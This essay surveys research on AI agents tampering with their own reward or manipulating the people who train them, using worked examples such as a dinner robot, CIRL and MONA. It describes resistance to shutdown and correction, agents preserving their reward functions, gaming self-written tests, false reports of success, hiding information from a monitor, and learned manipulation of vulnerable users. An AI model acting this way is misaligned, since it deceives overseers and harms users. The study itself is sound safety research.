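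Still, a designer could easily end up with two. An agent can keep improving its predictions of what people will say because it hears what they say, but it can't improve its likelihood in the same way because it never observes what they want. Unless the designer forces the two to agree, they will tend to diverge as the agent gains experience.

### A consistency test

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) start from an agent with two models and require them to agree. A judge with the true utility function looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's utility. The agent receives this reward through a sensor, which it may have altered, and uses the reward it observes as evidence about the true utility function. Everitt and Hutter call this approach value reinforcement learning.

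The agent's predictive model, B, gives the probability B(r | s) of observing reward r in state s. Its interpretive model, C, uses a prior C(u) over utility functions to give the probability C(r | s) that the true utility function assigns state s the value r.

Without further restrictions, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner. Once it observes a reward of 1, it rules out every utility function that gives the current state any other value. Its expected utility therefore equals the reward it observed, so fixing its sensor at the maximum reward is optimal.

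Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

An action is consistency-preserving if the reward probabilities the agent predicts for it match those implied by the agent's beliefs about utility. If the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, something other than the judge must be determining the reward.

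The condition restores conservation of expected evidence. For any utility function u and any state s that a permitted action might produce, the expected posterior is:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

= Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

= C(u)

The second line replaces B with C and writes out the posterior by Bayes's rule. C(r | s) then cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The agent's score for an action becomes the average utility of the resulting states, weighted by C(u), and no longer depends on the observed reward.

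The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that assigns probability 2/3 to a function that scores losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it at +1. A neutral position scores 0 under both. An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, which makes it certain that losing is good and gives it a score of 1. The condition forbids this. Losing with a sensor it hasn't tampered with has an expected score of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the restricted agent prefers the neutral position.

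A small simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions gave the expected result. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings all of those actions left the sensor intact.

The same test applies to the manipulative dinner robot. Its interpretive model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 after either question. Its predictive model gives the same probability after the neutral question but a probability of 1 after the leading one, so the test rules out the leading question. Everitt and Hutter expect their approach to extend to learning from people's words and actions, though their theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

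The test is useful because the designer only has to compare two sets of probabilities, rather than list the actions that count as tampering. But it works only if the two models agree about actions that don't tamper, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. Suppose 90% of guests want A, and the robot correctly predicts that the neutral question will get the answer "A" 82% of the time. If its interpretive model still has a prior of 0.5, it gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and the test forbids the neutral question too.

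Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring the prior from a few situations in which the designer is sure that the signal is genuine. For the dinner robot, this means finding the prior p for which 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82, which gives p = 0.9. In their simulation, two such situations were enough to recover the prior over all ten functions. But the dinner robot calculation assumes that the likelihood, based on 90% reliability, is already right. Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem because their judge always reports the true utility, which people do not always do.

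The test can also miss real tampering. If guests are equally likely to want A or B, a device that swaps every answer leaves "A" and "B" equally common, so the device passes the test. The robot has no incentive to install the device, because it expects 7.2 either way, but nothing prevents it from installing it by accident. The guest would then get 0.8 on average.

### People who don't know θ

The human in CIRL knows θ and acts on it sensibly. Armstrong objects that this is hardly a model of a person. People are often unsure what they want, and their mistakes are more varied than the random noise that researchers usually add to their models.

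A person's preferences can be causally prior to the robot's actions even if the person doesn't know what they are. A guest who has tasted neither dish may not know which they would enjoy, but there can still be a fact about which they would enjoy that the robot can't change. But what the guest says depends on what they have heard about the dishes, including from the robot. The robot's likelihood therefore has to describe how people form opinions about their own preferences and how the robot might sway those opinions.

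A less obvious problem arises when people are irrational but an agent assumes they are perfectly rational. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will refuse heroin if left alone but will ask for more after being forced to take it. It can explain both choices as rational by inferring that this person likes heroin when somebody forces it on them. Armstrong argues that the agent would then force the drug on them to satisfy this preference.

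Taylor replied that CIRL treats the true utility function as a historical fact, and Christiano said that people usually assume that values are fixed before the agent's first action. Both are right, but the problem remains. The inferred preference existed from the start, and the agent doesn't change it. The agent can satisfy every premise of the original argument, with its beliefs obeying conservation of expected evidence, and still do what a manipulative agent would do. The causal condition stops the agent from changing θ, but it can't ensure that θ describes what the person cares about.

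In CIRL's defence, one participant in the discussion reported that its authors knew about the problem and that Hadfield-Menell planned to work on agents that consider hypotheses about a person's reward function and psychology together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) later presented a faster way to solve CIRL games that also relaxes the assumption of human rationality. Designers can therefore use more realistic models of people, but they still have to find one. More data may not be enough because, as Taylor's apples example shows, different combinations of preferences and psychology can produce the same behaviour.

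A contributor who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning said that such algorithms are meant to learn short-term, practical preferences, not the whole of human values. Such an assistant could help people think through harder questions for themselves. Christiano had the impression that Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's authors, held a related view: an agent should learn how people want to deliberate about moral questions and then carry out that deliberation. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that this would help soon enough. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit from AI, because people understand so little about how they do it.

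### Orders to stop

A direct learner also decides for itself how informative each instruction is about θ, and ignores any it judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction is harmless when the instruction is mistaken, but that a learner with a misspecified likelihood may misjudge the instruction. They cite *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey. An AI is incorrigible if it resists correction by its users, for example by refusing to shut down.

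For example, suppose a robot's task is worth 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and stopping is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 20% chance of harm, so it expects 4 from carrying on. Its user, who can see what is happening, orders it to stop in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. The order should raise the robot's estimate of the chance of harm to 69%. Carrying on is then worth −10.8, so the robot should stop.

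| The robot's model | Probability of harm before the order | Probability of harm after the order | Value of carrying on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 69% | −10.8 | Stops |
| Prior too low | 1% | 8% | 7.5 | Carries on |
| Treats the order as uninformative | 20% | 20% | 4 | Carries on |

In all three cases θ is upstream of the robot's actions, and the robot updates by Bayes's rule. Two of the robots carry on because the designer gave them a wrong number. A higher prior or a better likelihood would fix either of them, but the robot can't discover the error by observing θ, and it has no reason to defer to someone who points out the error if its model discounts what that person says. If the designer leaves the harmful possibility out of the prior, no order to stop can persuade the robot that its task is harmful.

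## Other ways to cut the path from actions to the learned reward

A direct learner depends on a likelihood that it can't check against experience. Several other designs don't use one. They start from a reward function or learning process that people can observe and change, and alter how the agent takes it into account when planning.

### Three instructions about an envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual reward learning with an envelope that contains a reward function. Suppose people give a new agent one of these instructions:

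- Maximise the reward function that someone put in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had switched you on.

If the envelope was filled an hour ago, the agent can't change its contents, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If what counts is the contents an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. The last instruction makes this pointless, because a message written by the agent is no evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

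The same construction works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π₀, and the agent optimises the reward function it would have learned by following π₀. In an environment e, the probability of reward function R is then:

P(R | e) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, e) · P(R | h, ρ)

The sum averages the original process's output over all complete histories h, weighting each by its probability under the default policy in e. The agent's real policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

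The dinner robot for which the guest's answer defines the right dish asked the leading question because hearing "A" was worth 10. Suppose it instead optimises whatever preference the guest would have stated in reply to the neutral question. If it asks the neutral question, it hears that preference and expects 8, as before. If it asks the leading question, it hears "A" but learns nothing about how the guest would have answered the neutral one, so it serves A and expects only 5. The robot therefore asks the neutral question, and the guest gets 7.2 instead of 5.

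Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a twin network, a causal graph with two copies of most nodes. One copy shows the actual world, and the other shows the world that the agent predicts the default policy would have produced. Each reward depends on the state of the actual world and on the reward function in the default world. No arrow runs from the agent's actual actions to the default world, so the agent cannot change the reward function used to score it.

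People may still update a reward function in the actual world. Under assumptions like those for direct learning, this function affects the agent's score only through the agent's own later actions. The agent could only have reason to influence it to make it more informative about the reward function in the default world. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user makes updates can predict that the reward function would have rewarded diamonds under this policy, so it collects diamonds.

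### Choosing a default policy and predicting its results

The formula accepts any default policy, including a manipulative one. If the dinner robot's default were to ask the leading question, every guest would have said "A". The robot would serve A without asking anything and score itself 10, while the guest would get 5 on average. The process would be uninfluenceable only because the designer had already built the manipulation into the default policy.

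A good default is not necessarily a good way to behave. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. To decide who is an adult, it can ask for ID, which loses it a point, or judge by looks, which is right two times in three. A human checks 1% of the customers judged by looks, corrects any mistakes and deducts a point from the robot for each.

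This robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve everyone later. For a customer who looks underage, it expects a reward of about 0.99 from giving a wristband and 0 from withholding it, because the human rarely checks.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's default policy is to ask everyone for ID. The robot gains a point for serving anyone who would have received a wristband under that policy, meaning any adult. Following the policy would score −1 on average, but the robot uses it only to define who should get a drink. It now gives wristbands and drinks to the customers it believes are adults.

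The agent must also predict what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do this if the same stable mechanisms determine the reward function in both worlds. This is an advantage over direct learning, because the agent can observe people's updates but not θ. But an agent that has worked in a household for a year must predict what its owners would have wanted after a year without its work. Their lives may have changed so much that its experience is of little use for this prediction.

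A more serious drawback is that people often correct an agent in response to what it has done. Suppose a designer forgets to mention vases, and the owner adds a penalty after the robot breaks one. If the default policy is to stand still, no vase breaks in the default world, so nobody adds the penalty there. The robot may therefore keep breaking vases even if it understands the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real update for this reason.

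For cases where people need control in the actual world, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose tying the reward to random events that the agent cannot influence. If a human had checked a customer's ID, the bar robot would gain a point for serving an adult and lose a point for serving someone underage. It would get nothing for serving a customer whose ID had not been checked. Giving a wristband to someone who looks underage would then lower the robot's reward by about 0.003 on average, so it would prefer to withhold the wristband.

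In a design called a causal counterfactual, people attach a reward function to an event, such as pressing a button. Once the event is certain to happen whatever the agent does, the agent maximises that function. The designer has to find suitable random events, and in every history there must be some chance that one of them occurs.

### Scoring the future by today's reward function

Current-reward optimisation leaves the learned reward function open to change but stops the agent from gaining by changing it. An ordinary agent scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force at that time. A current-reward agent scores them all by the function in force now. If Rₜ is the reward function at time t and sₜ the state, the two agents at time k maximise the expected value of these sums over later times:

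ordinary agent: Σₜ Rₜ(sₜ)

current-reward agent: Σₜ Rₖ(sₜ)

The change removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards the agent counts today. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward functions.

The agent's goal can still change from one step to the next, so the agent may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive an update and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two agents by whether they plan for such changes in their goal.

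An agent that plans for updates to its reward function predicts that its later actions will serve whatever function is in force by then. This creates a causal path from its present action to the later reward function, then to its later action, the resulting state and the reward as measured by the current function. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the current function as it is. In the rocks and diamonds example, it avoids the user, leaves the faulty weights unchanged and collects rocks.

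An agent that ignores updates chooses each action as if it will always pursue its current goal. It plans as if changes to its reward function won't affect its later actions, so it has no reason to protect or change that function. It therefore does not avoid the user, who stands on the direct route to the objects. The user corrects the weights as the agent passes, and the agent then collects diamonds.

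The difference also appears in Cake or Death. The naive agent avoided asking because it knew that an answer would change its behaviour. An agent that ignored this change would expect to cause three deaths whether or not it asked, so it would score both options at 1.5. It would have no reason to seek or avoid an answer, and would not ask if asking had any downside.

Both designs assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly and that the current function scores only states of the world, not later reward functions. If other people can read the agent's reward function, for instance, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for updates also needs the reward function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might tamper with the function to see how the user reacts.

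Protecting the reward function helps if accidents are the main danger but does harm if the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore updates, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce agents that plan for updates.

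They also propose a combination, in which an agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to that process when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

### Paying for a change of values

In Armstrong's 2015 design for an indifferent agent, the agent's actions can still affect its future values, but the design cancels anything the agent could gain by changing them. The idea began with off switches, where Armstrong changes the AI's values so that it scores being switched off as highly as carrying on. Designers could also make an AI ignore a switch by convincing it that nobody would ever press it, but giving a powerful system false beliefs may have unpredictable results.

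Suppose the agent maximises u and then receives a signal to maximise v. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that it fails. When the change happens, the agent's new utility is:

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

The middle term subtracts the score the agent expects under its new values. The last term adds the score it would have expected had the change failed. Both are fixed once the change has happened, so from then on the agent maximises v.

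For example, a robot that makes coffee expects to score 5. If it switches to tea and expects to score 8, the formula subtracts 8 and adds 5, so its expected total is still 5. If it expects only 2 from tea, the formula subtracts 2 and adds 5, and the total is again 5. The robot therefore gains nothing by causing or blocking the switch, or by arranging to receive some other goal. Until the switch, it plans as if its present goal would last.

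If the robot knows it will switch to tea at noon, the formula would lead it to burn the whole supply of tea that morning to make one slightly better cup of coffee. Burning the tea lowers its expected tea score, but the formula then subtracts less, so the robot loses nothing. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this behavior, even though it may be undesirable.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the machinery that updates its values. It might dismantle an off switch for parts, or build other agents that have none. It does not try to learn better values either. Armstrong suggests adding a preference for learning. The agent would then no longer be fully indifferent, but designers could at least calculate the size of the deviation.

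The size of the compensation for shutting down matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a naive version that gives an agent the reward it would have expected from the moment it reached the off switch. The agent may still go around the switch if continuing from it is worth 4 but a route that avoids it is worth 6, because compensation of 4 is too small. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

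### Counting reward only along permitted paths

Counterfactual and current-reward learning both use a reward function that the agent's present action cannot affect. *Path-specific objectives* apply this idea to any part of the world. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the world into a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to its ends, and a robust part, which it may influence freely. For example, a person's preferences might be delicate, while the number of articles on a website might be robust.

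To score an action a, the agent imagines taking it while the delicate part, Z, develops as it would have done under a default action a₀:

score of a = expected reward if the agent takes a and Z develops as under a₀

In the causal graph, this removes every arrow into Z from the agent's present and later actions and from the robust state those actions affect, so the agent can no longer have an instrumental goal to influence Z.

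The designer can choose values for the delicate part, Z, in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually changes or hold Z at its present value. The paper treats counterfactual reward learning as a case of the trusted-policy method, with the reward function as the delicate part. Current-reward optimisation is a case of holding Z fixed.

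In a small example, an agent wants an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path. The agent can push this person into the river, and its reward function doesn't penalize doing so.

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed when it plans. It calculates that the short path will stay blocked whatever it does, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent observes this and takes the short path.

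The researchers also simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. An ordinary system gains by attracting predictable users and making their tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. Over 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the preferences reduced the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The trusted-policy version did slightly better than the others.

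But tastes still drifted, because users became more interested in anything they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Removing the agent's motive therefore protects the delicate part only if that part is stable, meaning it stays safe when nobody is trying to influence it. The researchers think it may be reasonable to assume stability for the program that computes a reward, or for political preferences that already withstand competing pressures, but they regard it as hard to prove.

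Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate over several steps. An early event may affect later rewards both directly, which is permitted, and through the delicate part, which is not. Separating these effects would require the same event to happen one way for the permitted path and another way for the forbidden one. No experiment can do that, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which the paper calls a complicated ethical decision.

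### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

A further option is to train the agent so that later rewards never count in favour of an earlier action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this short-sighted training with approval from an overseer who looks ahead. The agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises:

immediate reward of (s, a) + overseer's approval of (s, a)

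The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. An ordinary reinforcement learner would also count rewards from later steps. Leaving them out removes every path from the present action to a later reward that counts in the action's favour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, including later approval. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

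For the dinner robot, this would mean scoring the question and the dish separately. Hearing "A" makes the second step easier, but the question gets no credit for that. If the overseer approves of neutral questions and disapproves of leading ones, training favours the neutral question.

One MONA experiment has a similar structure. A language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them, so it helps set the standard by which it is judged. An evaluator rewards tests for being valid and correct but does not check whether they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

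Another experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no such effect on its decisions.

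The method depends on where the approval comes from. The researchers also tried basing each summary's approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals returned, because the approval now rewarded summaries that influenced the decision. The overseer must therefore judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out.

This limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of such a move, so an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn it. MONA also does not prevent manipulation that pays off within one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues offer MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for those of early 2025.

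These methods assume an overseer whose approval is good enough to learn from. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the overseer with simple learned models in a third test environment from the original work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never did. The best agent trained with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared to 99.9% with perfect approval.

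This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most set-ups only once. The agent usually failed at everything, so it had little chance to cheat. Longer training might have improved its work or taught it to block the camera.

### How the designs compare

The table includes direct learning for comparison. Each entry assumes that the design's own conditions hold.

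| Design | Arrow removed | Incentive left | Willingness to accept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | From actions to the intended reward function | To make people's words and actions more informative | Follows corrections that it judges informative |
| Counterfactual reward learning | From actions to the reward function that counts | To find out what the default policy would have taught it | Ignores corrections that the default would not have produced |
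| Current-reward optimisation, planning for updates | From later reward functions to the rewards counted today | To preserve today's reward function | Resists |
| Current-reward optimisation, ignoring updates | The same, and from later reward functions to the later actions it plans | None to influence its reward function | Accepts, but does not seek correction |
| Indifference | None; a payment cancels the gain | To sacrifice what it will value later for small gains now | Accepts planned changes, but does not maintain the means of making them |
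| Path-specific objectives | From actions to the delicate part of the world | To influence everything else, with possible side effects on the delicate part | Has no reason to interfere if the designer treats the means of correction as delicate |
| Myopic training with far-sighted approval | From the present action to later rewards that count in its favour | To win approval for the present step, if necessary by deception | Has no trained incentive to prevent later corrections |

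## Proposals in which the learned preferences depend on the AI's actions

Companies train chatbots on users' ratings, and video recommenders on clicks and viewing time. These data depend on what the system has just done. A direct learner would treat them as evidence about a preference it can't change, but developers often score such systems by the ratings and clicks themselves, or by a reward function fitted to them.

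### Preferences, beliefs and records

Suppose a robot scores a point when its guest presses a thumbs-up button. The guest wanted dish B, but the robot has only A. The robot might get the guest to like A, which changes the guest's preferences. It might claim that the dish is B, which changes the guest's beliefs. Or it might press the button itself, which changes only the record of the guest's judgement. The paths are:

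- action → preferences → judgement → record → reward
- action → beliefs → judgement → record → reward
- action → record → reward

Blocking one path leaves the others open. If the designer locks the button, the robot can still lie about the dish. A label on the dish would expose the lie, but the robot could still influence the guest's tastes. Ratings alone may never reveal this influence, because a guest who has come to like A gives it an honest thumbs-up.

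### The dispute over Dewey's learner

Dewey's formula weights each utility function by its probability given a complete history. Armstrong prefers to work with possible worlds:

score of a = Σ P(w | e, a) · Σᵤ u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

The first sum runs over worlds w, and e is the agent's evidence so far. Many people replace P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), which doesn't depend on the world, and this produces the naive Cake or Death problem. Armstrong says Dewey mixes the two formulas, because worlds that look the same to the agent share the same history.

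For example, suppose a guest packs their favourite dish, equally likely to be A or B, in an opaque lunchbox. The robot only has to deliver the box, and delivering the right dish is worth 1. The box contains whichever dish the guest wants, so delivering it is worth 1 in either case. But the robot's history is the same in both cases, and Dewey's formula scores that history separately under each utility function. The function that rewards delivering A gives it 0.5, because the box contains A half the time. The function that rewards delivering B also gives it 0.5, so the weighted total is only 0.5. Opening the box first would raise the total to 1, so the robot would give up almost half a point to look inside and then deliver the same dish.

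Armstrong's criticism is therefore sound, but it applies only when the utility functions depend on things the agent can't observe. If they depend only on the history, the two formulas agree, because averaging P(C(u) | w) over the worlds that fit a history gives P(U | h). The mistake also doesn't explain why an agent would manipulate anyone.

Switching to worlds doesn't prevent manipulation either. Dewey, in *value loading*, gives the example of an AI that completely trusts its programmers, so it gives the cake function a probability of 1 in every world where they have said that cake is better than death. This AI distinguishes between worlds correctly, but it can still gain by getting the programmers to say whatever is convenient. The article warns that the formula is still vulnerable to the sophisticated Cake or Death problem.

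One of Armstrong's readers replied that a fully probabilistic version of Dewey's learner would not manipulate people, because it would treat their words as evidence. If it learned about morality from button presses, for instance, it would have no reason to press the button itself, since in its model morality is only one of several possible causes of a press.

The reply holds for a learner that derives its probabilities from a causal model with a fixed θ. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's paper, Dewey mentions that the agent can't deliberately raise the probability of a utility function if its probabilities are well behaved. A designer who simply stipulates P(U | h) has no guarantee that the agent can't do this.

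With stipulated probabilities, the learner isn't really uncertain about its goal. We can combine all its utility functions into one:

V(h) = Σᵤ U(h) · P(U | h)

V is a fixed function of the history, and the agent maximises it like any other function. For the dinner robot that treats the guest's answer as final, V is 10 if the guest says "A" and gets A, and 6 if the guest says "B" and gets B. The robot's question affects what the guest says, which affects the score, so the robot is rewarded for getting the guest to say "A". This gives it an incentive to influence the record of the guest's judgement, and changing the guest's beliefs or preferences is useful only as a way to change that record.

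Designers may end up with such a rule because the alternative is hard to build. The reader who defended Dewey conceded that nobody knows how to write down the causal model Dewey's learner needs. Pointing an early system at an input field is much easier than defining the fact behind what people type there.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy to score well on a reward model that developers have fitted to human judgements. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others as an example of learning from people's preferences between trajectories (stretches of an agent's behaviour). The causal analysis depends on when people make their judgements.

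If the developers collect all the judgements, fit the reward model and freeze it before they start to optimise the policy, the policy's actions can't affect the reward model unless it can tamper with the computer that stores it. The policy can't raise its score by changing what people want, because the model was fitted to judgements they had already made.

Freezing the reward model does not protect people's beliefs. The evaluators judged outputs by what they believed after reading them, so the reward model learned any mistakes they made. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of someone who praises a credible-sounding summary that misses key points.

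Suppose evaluators approved 80% of plain, accurate summaries and 90% of polished summaries that left out something important. A reward model that has learned these rates will score the polished summaries higher, so the policy will learn to write them. The policy never interacts with the evaluators, but training has selected text that would have misled them. Such text can also mislead users and the people who evaluate the next version.

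If developers keep updating the reward model on judgements of the policy's own outputs, another path opens:

action → evaluators' beliefs or preferences → judgements → updated reward model → later score

If the learned preferences depend on the AI's actions, the learning process is riggable. Everitt and colleagues want an agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, but such an agent may also earn it by changing the reward function. They call it feedback tampering when an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains its reward function. The agent may also bypass people altogether. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. The only exception they note is an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, since it has nothing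 to gain from a change.

Suppose evaluators who have read many polished summaries come to expect polish, and their approval of such summaries rises from 90% to 95%. If training counts scores from later rounds, the policy gains 0.05 on every later summary by causing this change, but it gets no credit for the change when only the current round counts. The evaluators' expectations may still change in either case. Developers can separate the rounds by training a new model from scratch on each round's feedback, so no model receives later rewards from people it has already influenced.

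Ward and colleagues point out that people have to see an output before they can judge it, so even when the rounds are separated, the output may influence their judgement within a single interaction.

Scalable oversight tries to improve people's judgements by giving them a helper AI, which might point out an error in a summary or warn of an attempt at manipulation. This can make people harder to fool, but the system's behaviour can still influence their preferences and, through them, their feedback. The system now also has an incentive to deceive the helper. Ward and colleagues add that the helper might join the system in manipulating the person, depending on what goals the two have learned. They find similar incentives when the helper examines the system's internal workings instead of its outputs, because the system may then gain by disguising its reasoning.

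### Training on users' approval and engagement

A system trained on its own users' reactions may also know a lot about the people who judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal their opinions, moods and weaknesses in conversation, and a model can learn to treat each of them differently.

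A recommender may optimise for clicks, likes or viewing time. Ward and colleagues describe how its recommendations affect users' preferences and moods, which in turn affect their engagement. The recommender is therefore rewarded for making people easier to engage, as well as for finding things they already want. The researchers consider it unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative.

Their analysis also shows that penalising a recommender for changing users' preferences can create a bad incentive. If the penalty compares those preferences with what they would have been without the recommender, the recommender could gain by keeping users close to that baseline, even if this meant discouraging them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this incentive because it ignores the effect on preferences instead of penalising it.

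Developers sometimes defend training on user feedback as a way to avoid the errors of a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender whose developers tried both methods. They argue that feedback from users directly reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers intended. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on different groups of users, they report the following gains:

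| Measure | Trained with a reward model | Trained on user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Viewing time | +0.537% | +0.610% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% |

User feedback did better on all three measures. It removes the errors of a model that only predicts what users will do, but the AI's actions can still affect the learned preferences by changing the users. The report's argument relies on what users watch reflecting what they want, and the tests measured only what they watched.

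Approval rates and viewing time can rise either because an AI serves people's preferences or because it changes them. Suppose a new recommender raises the share of users who click from 50% to 60%. It may have found videos that more people already wanted, or it may have changed what people want. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to the old or new version, then showing both groups the same neutral selection and comparing their choices. A lasting difference would suggest that preferences had changed, though users might also have formed new habits or beliefs about the app.

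Users may also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses how users adapt their prompts to a language model's earlier answers. A model can raise its average score by leading users to send the kinds of prompts it handles well, even if it does no better on any particular prompt.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 50% of difficult ones. If users send equal numbers of each, it succeeds 70% of the time. If they give up on some difficult requests, so that 80% of what they send is simple, it succeeds 82% of the time. Users might still want help with the difficult tasks but no longer believe the model can provide it, so the model's failures may have changed their beliefs and not their preferences. The paper also notes that such adaptation can be desirable, because a test may not show that a new model is better until users have discovered what it can do.

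Personalisation may make these paths more common. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model fits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on the average favours directness for everyone. Gârbacea recommends systems that keep learning about each user from ratings, corrections, edits and engagement.

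The variable being learned is then a profile of one person, and the system's earlier answers help produce the behaviour that updates the profile. Gârbacea sees the key challenge as distinguishing a user's stable preferences from passing noise, but a preference can be stable even if the system created it. A system that only fits each answer to the current profile gains nothing by changing the person, but if training also rewards it for later engagement, it may gain by making the person, and hence the profile, easier to satisfy. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of psychological manipulation but considers it manageable with limits on personalisation that keep the same safety rules for everyone.

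### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a language model learns when training rewards it for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and had it talk with users simulated by language models for one or two turns at a time. They labelled the conversations that users rated especially well or badly, trained the model on these labels, and collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

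The experiment had 28 variations on four situations and used 128,000 different opening prompts. In each situation, some of the users' feedback could reward bad behaviour:

| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence | A wish the user already had |
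| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To claim success, change the subject or question the trip | Beliefs, and sometimes the wish to book |
| Advice on whether to do something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users did it | Beliefs and, through them, choices |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | An opinion the user already held |

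The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The method found them by random sampling, even though the original model rarely misbehaved except in some of the advice conversations. The same pattern appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful answers. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not directly mention gullibility.

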